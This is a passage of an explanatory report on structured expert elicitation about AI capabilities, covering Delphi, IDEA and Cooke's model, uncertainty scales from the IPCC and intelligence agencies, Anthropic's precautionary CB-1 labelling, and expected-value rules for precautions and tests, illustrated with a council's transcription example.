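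### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The OECD's panels used a version of the Delphi method, in which panellists answer questions over several rounds and receive feedback between them. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the full method, in which the panellists are also anonymous and the average of their final answers becomes the group's judgement. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the others. In laboratory experiments, Delphi groups have usually been more accurate than ordinary meetings and than the averaged answers of people working alone, but they have not consistently beaten other structured methods.

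*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI, conducted between 2014 and 2024. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger one, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds, they asked 272 experts how likely and how severe the harm from 24 risks would be over five years. That is a different question from what AI can do now, but the study shows why an organiser should collect written reasons. Several experts explained that their ratings of the risk to the welfare of AI systems reflected doubts about the framing and not a view of the risk, which the organisers could not have learned from the ratings alone.

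In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and how sure they are, as a percentage, that the truth lies in that range. The organiser then shows everyone the anonymised answers, and a facilitator leads a discussion of what the question means and what evidence people have. Everyone then answers again in private, and the organiser averages the results. The protocol does not aim for agreement, whereas Delphi rounds often continue until the experts agree, and some may agree only because they are tired of the argument.

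Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried this with 76 people and 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on one reef. They could later check 13 of the answers. After the discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. The study had no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from people simply thinking again.

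Neither method checks whether the experts are any good. Cooke's classical model does, by mixing in questions whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, another with a 50% chance and a third with a 95% chance. If her ranges are accurate, the truth should fall outside the outer two values about one time in ten. The probability that such an expert would miss at least k times on ten independent questions is

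P(k) = Σ C(10, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 10.

Three misses give 0.07 and could be bad luck, but five give 0.002 and almost certainly aren't. The full model also takes into account how often the true answer falls on each side of her middle value. It multiplies the resulting score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and uses the product as her weight in the group's average. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

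Colson and Cooke's review of 33 studies suggests that such checks are worthwhile. Of about 320 established experts, only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. In one study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, the model gave weight to only two of the nine experts. The weighted average scored 0.928 for accuracy, while an equal average of all nine scored 0.044. This comparison favors the weighted average because it uses the same questions that set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same criticism of earlier comparisons.

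### Known-answer questions about AI

Colson and Cooke call finding good known-answer questions a challenge. For present AI it is fairly easy, because the organiser can create new answers by running tests. The council could ask its panel to predict in how many of 40 new recordings a particular product will name every speaker correctly, then run it on them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) prefers questions of this kind, about results that do not exist yet, to questions about the past. Panel members also cannot look up the answers to such questions.

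Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, made such questions from published scores. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark and asked a panel of language models to estimate it from the other agents' rates. Their results show that a panel can make good best guesses and still understate its uncertainty. The two strongest panels were typically wrong by about five percentage points, but across all the models tested, the panellists' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

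The questions should cover several products and tasks. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a well-calibrated expert can get a very low score when one anomaly affects many of the questions. If all ten questions concern one transcription product that its supplier improved last week, an expert who missed the news may get them all wrong.

These weights also have limits. The tests don't measure how a product will behave in a real council chamber, and someone who predicts test scores well may still be a poor judge of that.

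### Seven experts and a benchmark

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a panel what a benchmark result implies about a model's usefulness elsewhere. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, they held a two-hour online workshop on AI and malware, following the IDEA protocol.

The experts were told to assume that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating working malware. They then saw five tasks from Cybench, a collection of security problems, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of creating the malware if that task was the hardest its language model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to answer again.

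Murray and colleagues invited 20 people, and seven answered every question. They dropped the answers of two participants who had misread the question. On average, the rest thought that the models of the time would raise the group's chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

That last range is wide largely because the experts met in two separate groups and the groups reached different conclusions. Group A thought a model that could solve hard technical problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought real malware work was much messier than isolated puzzles, so solving the puzzles meant little. On the second task, the average first answer was 43% in group A and 27% in group B. Discussion within the groups moved these averages only to about 42% and 28%.

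An organiser who had convened only one of these groups would have seen much closer agreement and might have trusted it. With four people in one group and three in the other, the difference may reflect who was in which. It may also have grown during the discussion of the first task. In group B, one person's estimate for that task fell from 75% to 30% after the five-minute discussion, perhaps because someone cleared up a mistake or because the others had all said about 25%. A panel with enough members should hold two separate discussions, so that the organiser can check whether the groups differ before trusting the agreement within either one.

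More puzzles of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because the two groups were not arguing about models' scores. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to real use, such as trials that compare people working with and without AI.

The experts also asked whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and some made different assumptions when they answered. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out a later version of the approach, defines it as succeeding more than nine times in ten. Some disagreement will remain even with clear definitions. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates for a fuller attack scenario, and their answers varied more as the benchmark task got harder.

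### Whom to ask

A good judge of present AI would know what current systems do, understand the task, and express doubt as a probability. Few people meet all three requirements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes a shortage of people who know both AI development and the fields it might endanger. It also leaves open whether superforecasters can help with technical questions. AI researchers have gaps in their knowledge of their own field too, as the poker milestone suggested. Baret, Révai and colleagues observe in an OECD chapter on methods that a language specialist may underrate AI on questions with pictures.

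The usual signs of expertise don't identify the best judges. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts. But when participants were asked for ranges with an 80% chance of containing the truth, the typical woman's ranges contained it 81% of the time and the typical man's 61%, though the women's ranges were somewhat wider. Colson and Cooke report that experts' rankings of one another reflect reputation rather than performance.

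Panellists still need to know enough to understand the questions, as the reef participants all did. Someone who has never used a transcription product can't name one that works. The organiser should choose people who between them cover the different kinds of knowledge, and use the known-answer questions to find out who judges well. The council might recruit four people who build or test speech systems, four who take minutes (at least two of them Welsh speakers), and three forecasters with a scored record. That makes 11, which allows for dropouts. Hemming and colleagues found that their 58 remaining participants together did no better than an average group of five to nine, and they advise recruiting 10 to 12 because about a quarter withdrew.

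Recruitment can be slow and costly. The OECD approached about 190 people for one survey and received 33 completed forms. More than half of the experienced scientists who were offered €800 finished it, but fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship did. Baret and colleagues say that people in industry often hesitate to take part because of business secrecy. Yet they may be the only ones who know about unreleased systems. A form could let them say that their answer rests on a system they can't name, so the organiser at least knows why it differs from the others.

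### Two panels with the same average

Suppose all ten experts on one panel say there is a 50% chance that a capability exists, while on another panel five say 5% and five say 95%. Both panels average 50%, but the organiser's next step should be different for each.

If pᵢ is expert i's probability and p̄ is the average, the total uncertainty divides into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

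The first term on the right is each expert's own doubt, and the second is the disagreement between experts. For the panel where everyone says 50%, the sum is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. For the divided panel, it is 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025, so disagreement accounts for 81% of the uncertainty.

When all ten experts say 50%, more discussion is unlikely to help, since nobody claims to know. Cooke's weights can't help either, because any weighted average of those answers is still 50%. The organiser needs new evidence, from a test or from someone who has used the systems.

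The divided panel may already have the evidence it needs to settle the question. The organiser should ask the five who said 95% which system they have in mind, and ask the others what that system lacks. If one side has seen a result that the other hasn't, sharing it may end the dispute. If the two sides are applying different standards, the organiser should rewrite the question and ask again. If they still disagree, the organiser should run a test that both sides have agreed in advance to treat as decisive. The weight given to each expert also matters, since it could move the average anywhere from 5% to 95%.

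### One question in full

For the transcription of bilingual meetings, a complete question might read as follows.

> A Welsh council buys the best transcription product on sale on 1 December 2026 for no more than £20 a meeting. It runs the product on 100 new recordings of two-hour meetings, made with the microphones in its own chamber, in which speakers switch between English and Welsh. Nobody corrects the output. A transcript passes if it names every speaker correctly and has no error that changes the meaning of a motion, a vote or a decision. The standard is met if at least 95 transcripts pass. (1) Which is most likely: (a) the standard is already met; (b) it is not met, but some system has produced a passing transcript at least once; (c) no system has produced one, but a team could build a product that meets the standard within six months for £200,000, using only methods published by 1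 December 2026; (d) none of these; or (e) you don't know enough to say? (2) Which system do you have in mind, and how do you know what it can do? If the standard is not met, which part does the system fail? (3) What is the probability that at least 95 transcripts would pass? (4) What are the lowest and highest plausible numbers of passing transcripts, what is your best guess, and how sure are you that the range contains the true number? (5) What are your main reasons? Please write them down before you see anyone else's answers.

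The cut-off for methods closes a gap left in the OECD's revised instructions. The question describes a test result because the council could eventually check it. But a product with a long-run success rate of 95% would succeed on at least 95 of 100 recordings in only about 62% of such tests. The instructions should therefore explain that an expert who is sure the rate is exactly 95% should answer 62%, not 100%.

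Even if the council can run this test, a panel is useful because someone would have to check 200 hours of bilingual speech. The panel can tell the council whether the test is worth running and which product to try. If, in answer to item 2, no panelist names a system that comes close, testing a few recordings may be enough.

A random half of the experts should see the standard as "at least 95 pass" and the others as "no more than five fail". The two mean the same thing, so a consistent gap between the halves would be a framing effect. A small panel can't detect this effect with one question. If individual answers typically vary by about 25 percentage points, a gap of 30 points between two groups of five could easily be chance. With a list of 40 capabilities, the organiser can swap the wordings so that each expert sees each version for half the capabilities. The average gap across the list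 would then have a standard error of about 2.5 points, if chance differences are independent across capabilities.

After the first answers, the facilitator should ask people at both ends of the range to explain their answers. Any private follow-up should include everyone or a random sample. Anthropic followed up with only one side, which could correct mistakes in only one direction. Panelists should give their second answers during the meeting. Baret and colleagues report that OECD experts often said in discussion how they would change a rating but never went back to the survey to change it. The malware panel set aside two and a half minutes per task for second answers, and its members revised theirs.

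Some of these steps have much better support than others.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Private answers, then discussion, then private answers again | Tested. Hemming and colleagues found improvement, but had no control group. |
| A range and a stated confidence, as in item 4 | Tested. Earlier experiments that Hemming and colleagues cite found that this format reduces overconfidence. |
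| Averaging the answers of five to nine people | Tested on the reef questions, where larger numbers added nothing. |
| Weights from known-answer questions | Tested in other fields, though often on the same questions that set the weights. Their use for people judging AI is an inference. |
| Different wordings for random halves | Large surveys show that wording changes forecasts about AI. Swapping wordings across a small panel's list is an inference. |
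| An "already met" option | Inference from the surveys that dated finished milestones to the future. |
| Naming a system and the part of the standard it fails | Inference from the OECD panels, whose members pictured different systems. |
| Two separate discussions | Inference from the malware panel. |
| Follow-up in both directions | Inference from arithmetic and from Anthropic's survey. |

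## How to record doubt about a capability and act on it

After a panel gives its probabilities, someone usually turns them into words, because "likely" fits into a list of capabilities more easily than a set of numbers. Decision-makers may then read those words quite differently from how the panel meant them. The best evidence of how large this difference can be comes from reports on climate change.

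### How people read "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives each of seven phrases a range of probabilities. "Very unlikely", for example, means 10% or less. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a test of whether readers understand the phrases as intended. The researchers showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the IPCC intended, and the lowest and highest values it might have meant.

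One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table of ranges at any time. A third group saw the official range beside the phrase in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

When the sentence contained no numbers, participants' median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Printing a range beside the phrase lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, still outside the official range. Participants consistently erred towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of them took "very likely", which officially means at least 90%, to mean less than 70%. Printing the numbers cut the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

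The table of ranges helped less. For the four main phrases, participants' lowest and highest values both fell within the official range 13.5% of the time if they could open the table, and 6.1% of the time if they couldn't.

The results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem, because three of the six sentences with those phrases contained a second negative. In one, the unlikely outcome was that future cyclones would not become more intense.

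A later study found the same pattern in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results. Almost 11,000 people each read eight IPCC sentences. Half had the table of ranges, as readers of the IPCC's reports do, and half saw the range in each sentence.

| Phrase and official range | Estimates within the range, table only | Estimates within the range, numbers in the sentence |
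|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely (0–10%) | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely (0–33%) | 37% | 43% |
| Likely (66–100%) | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely (90–100%) | 19% | 37% |

Printing the numbers helped with every phrase, but most estimates were still outside the official ranges. One of the researchers thinks people's opinions affect how they interpret the phrases, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. If so, better wording can't remove all of the error. However, the 2009 experiment found no consistent link between participants' estimates and their attitudes to the climate.

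Budescu also blames the official ranges, which are narrower and more extreme at both ends than what people ordinarily mean by the phrases. When he and his colleagues based the ranges on ordinary usage, the share of estimates that fell within them rose from 26% to about 40%. Part of that gain is automatic, because more estimates fall within a wider range.

A probability is harder to interpret when the event is vague. In the 2009 experiment, people took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues therefore advise writers to define the event before attaching a probability to it. Readers of "AI can very likely summarise" have to guess both the probability and what counts as summarising.

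### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Suppose ten engineers agree that a transcription product has a 20% chance of meeting the council's standard. They might have tested it on a hundred recordings or only read the supplier's brochure. The probability is the same either way, but a planner should trust it much more if the engineers ran the tests.

The IPCC uses two scales to record this difference. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) uses *likelihood* for a probability and *confidence* for how well the evidence supports a finding. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It depends on the evidence, which lead authors rate as limited, medium or robust, and on the degree of agreement, which they rate as low, medium or high. Readers should not convert a confidence level into a probability.

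The IPCC guidance also tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" (33–66%) when they don't know. That phrase would hide a lack of evidence or a disagreement among experts. If all ten members of a panel answer 50% because they have no information, the right description is "limited evidence". If half answer 5% and half answer 95%, it is "low agreement".

Even experienced authors find it hard to distinguish the two scales. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, describes criticism that authors used the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remained unclear.

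Intelligence agencies have their own scales. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a "Probability Yardstick" of seven ranges and separate ratings for analysts' confidence. The UK government explains that analysts use words because most intelligence does not come in numbers, so exact percentages could make a judgement look too precise. The American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, also has seven ranges and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

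The scales give the same words different meanings.

| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | Term for a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 0–33% | 66–100% | About as likely as not |
| US intelligence | 20–45% | 55–80% | Unlikely |
| UK intelligence | 25–35% | 55–75% | Realistic possibility |

Anyone who writes "unlikely" in a document about AI should therefore print the number beside it, even if the document follows an official scale.

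### What "most experts agree" leaves out

The best-known lists of what AI can and can't do use no numbers or scale to record doubt. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024 listed three things that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI could do and three that it could not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, lists five of each.

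| Subject | May 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Can talk fluently over several turns | Can talk fluently in many languages |
| Code | Can assist programmers and write short programs | Can write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks |
| Maths and science | Can solve textbook problems | Can solve exam-style problems at graduate level |
| Images and video | Not listed | Can make highly realistic images and short clips |
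| Research | Not listed | Can contribute, for example by reviewing literature |
| New ideas | Cannot develop entirely novel, complex ideas | Cannot solve maths and science problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning |
| False statements | Cannot reliably avoid them | Cannot avoid them with very high reliability |
| Robotics | Cannot do useful tasks such as housework | Cannot do useful tasks such as housework |
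| Long projects | Not listed | Cannot carry out multi-day projects independently |
| Languages with little online text | Not listed | Cannot perform as well as in English |

No entry moved from "cannot" to "can" in those 21 months, although AI improved greatly. The writers recorded progress by raising the level of entries already on the "can" list, for example from textbook problems to graduate problems. They also narrowed the entry on new ideas to problems in mathematics and science.

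A new entry on the list doesn't necessarily mean that AI has changed. The 2024 report described image generators and short AI-made videos in its main text but left them out of the list. The writers added weaknesses in long projects and less common languages because they decided these were worth listing, not because AI had become worse at them.

"Most experts" could mean 55% or 95%, and neither list gives a count. AI's mathematical results made the entry on novel insight out of date within months. If a count had shown that a third of the experts doubted that entry in February, readers could have treated it with caution. The entry on multi-day projects also needs rechecking, because AI's time horizons on software tasks grew quickly in 2026.

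The 2024 report records doubt better in another passage, which pairs each skill with a weakness, such as broad knowledge with inconsistency and creativity with invented facts. A planner who reads that AI has broad knowledge but may contradict itself can see what to check.

### "Has" and "treated as having"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could not clearly rule this out, so it applied AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of security measures and limits on use, as a "precautionary, provisional action". It released Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, under the ordinary safeguards.

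This was a decision about safeguards, and it did not settle whether the capability existed. Because the safeguards were a precaution, they would not have justified listing "AI help with weapons" as an existing capability.

Later system cards make the mistake easier. By 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic wrote in June that it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and wrote the same about Opus 5 in July.

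In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model's status in three ways. The summary says Anthropic judges that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities. The main text says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes the threshold, and notes that Anthropic had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having passed. The test results support the view that the model "may cross" it. Someone who reads only the summary will be more certain than the evidence justifies.

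Readers can't infer what Anthropic believes about CB-2 from its safeguards either. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold, but still restricted access to its advanced biological abilities. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, most of Anthropic's case rests on weaknesses in judgement, ideas and technical advice that appeared when people probed the model. That may be good evidence, but its strength depends heavily on who probed the model.

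Treating a model as dangerous is often sensible, but it weakens the incentive to find out whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This saves Anthropic effort, since its next step would be the same either way. But the answer still matters to a health ministry that wants to know whether the danger is real, and to a developer about to release a similar model without safeguards.

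### A note to go beside the label

An uncertainty note keeps the evidence about a capability separate from the decision. The table contains a template and an example for CB-1, based on Anthropic's September card. The review date is only a suggestion.

| Part of the note | What to write | Entry for Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that names the task and who is doing it | Without safeguards, the model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
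| Date | When the evidence was current | 1 September 2026 |
| Systems considered | Models, tools and settings, and any important omissions | Mythos 5.1 with web search and research tools. Experts mostly used an earlier version without the usual refusals. The note does not cover other companies' models. |
| Standard | The success rate or amount of help that counts | "Significantly help", with no number attached |
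| Spread of answers | Individual answers or a range, as well as any average | On a scale of usefulness from 0 to 4, one chemist gave 0, while two rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The biologists' median was 2. Anthropic gives no probability that the claim is true. |
| Kind of disagreement | Facts, meaning, both or unknown | Unknown. The chemists may have tried different scenarios or expected different things from an assistant. |
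| Evidence that would settle it | A result that both sides would accept in advance | A randomised trial in which people with basic scientific training work on harmless stand-ins, large enough to detect a doubling of their odds of success |
| Review date | A date, and an event that would bring it forward | 1 March 2027, or the release of a stronger model |

The decision goes on a separate line, such as "Safeguards in force as a precaution".

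Filling in the note exposes a weakness in the evidence, because the claim is about people with basic training but the ratings came from specialists. A score of 2 on their scale means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic's automated tests don't settle whether the model helps people with basic training. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on virology questions where experts averaged 0.22, but Active Site's trial showed that a model can do well on such questions without measurably helping beginners finish laboratory work.

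The note should also identify any judgement that rests only on an assumption, as the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* require of intelligence analysts. For example, the decision-maker needs to know if the experts assumed that a beginner would notice a model's mistakes.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose the council can pay £10,000 to add a break clause to its five-year contract with the minute-takers. If software can already do the job, the clause will save £100,000. If it can't, the council will have wasted the £10,000.

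Let p be the probability that the capability exists, C the cost of the precaution, and L the loss it would avert. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution costs C whether or not the capability exists, so it is worth taking when

C < p × L, or p > C / L.

The clause costs £10,000 (C) and the loss would be £100,000 (L), so the cut-off is 10%. An answer of "under 50%", the lowest option in Anthropic's staff survey, therefore doesn't show whether the clause is worth its cost, because it covers probabilities on both sides of the cut-off. The expected loss is £1,000 at 1% and £45,000 at 45%.

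A council can decide from a range of probabilities only if the cut-off for buying the break clause lies outside that range. The American and British ranges for "unlikely" start at 20% and 25%, both above the cut-off, so the council should buy the clause. The IPCC's range starts at zero and includes the cut-off, so it doesn't settle the decision. If an adviser writes "very unlikely" in the IPCC's sense, the council should not buy the clause. But a typical reader in the 2009 experiment, who took the phrase to mean 33%, would buy it.

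For this decision, the council needs only the panel's average probability. The expected loss is the same whether everyone says 50% or half say 5% and half say 95%.

The rule depends on several assumptions, including that the precaution averts the whole loss. If it averts only a share e, the cut-off rises to C / (e × L), which is 20% for a precaution that works half the time. L must also be the expected loss if the capability exists, not the worst possible loss. For a dangerous capability, L is the harm from its use multiplied by the chance that someone will use it.

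The rule also treats a 10% chance of losing £100,000 as being as bad as losing £10,000 for certain. A council that could not survive the larger loss should act at a lower probability than the rule gives. The cost of a precaution should also include the harm it does. Anthropic accepts, for instance, that its cybersecurity filters will block some legitimate work.

If L is very large, the cut-off can be too small for a panel to estimate. When the loss is a million times the cost, the cut-off is 0.0001%, which no expert can reliably distinguish from 0.01%. The decision then depends more on whether the safeguard works and how else the money could be spent.

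### Acting on a capability that doesn't work

The council could also make the opposite mistake and replace its minute-takers with software that turns out to be unreliable. Suppose replacing them saves £40,000 if the software works, but costs £160,000 in corrections and disputes if it doesn't. If G is the gain and D the damage, the council should replace them only when

p × G > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (G + D).

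Here the cut-off is 160 / 200, or 80%. If the panel puts the probability at 40%, the council should buy the break clause and keep its minute-takers. The same evidence supports both decisions, which is another reason to label a capability by its use.

A high test score is a weak reason to replace staff because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even a pop-up advertisement can derail an AI agent's whole task. A low score is an equally weak reason to remove safeguards, since better prompts might raise it.

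Mastrandrea and colleagues note that authors can word a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed dangers, and that each choice emphasises different information. The label "treated as having" a capability guards against missed dangers, so a company that read it as a recommendation of the model's scientific skill might buy a model that lacks that skill.

### When to wait for a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early, with measures that may not work, and waiting while people remain exposed to harm. The council can avoid this choice if it has time to test the software before signing the contract.

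A perfect test would let it buy the break clause only if the software worked, at an expected cost of p × C. Without the test, its expected cost is C or p × L, whichever is smaller. The most it should pay for the test is the difference:

V = min(C, p × L) − p × C.

| Probability that the software works | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|
| 1% | £900 |
| 10% | £9,000 |
| 50% | £5,000 |
| 95% | £500 |

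The test is most useful at the cut-off, where the council is least sure what to do. At 1% or 95%, the council should usually decide without running it.

Waiting costs more if the loss can occur before the result arrives. Suppose p is 50%, and a tenth of the £100,000 would be lost during the test. The expected loss from waiting is then £5,000, which cancels out the value of the test. If the precaution is easy to reverse, a decision-maker in that position should take it first and test afterwards. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, applying safeguards it called provisional while it continued to evaluate the model.

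Real tests also make mistakes, and a weak one may be unable to change the decision. Suppose a regulator had started with a 50% probability that AI doubles beginners' odds of success, and that Active Site's trial, with its 36% chance of detecting such an effect, had a 5% chance of a false alarm. After a negative result, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 40%.

With a cut-off of 10%, the regulator should keep the safeguards, as it would have without the trial. The trial would need about a 90% chance of detecting the effect for a negative result to bring the probability below 10%. At the completion rates Active Site saw, that would take more than 400 people in each group, over five times as many as took part.
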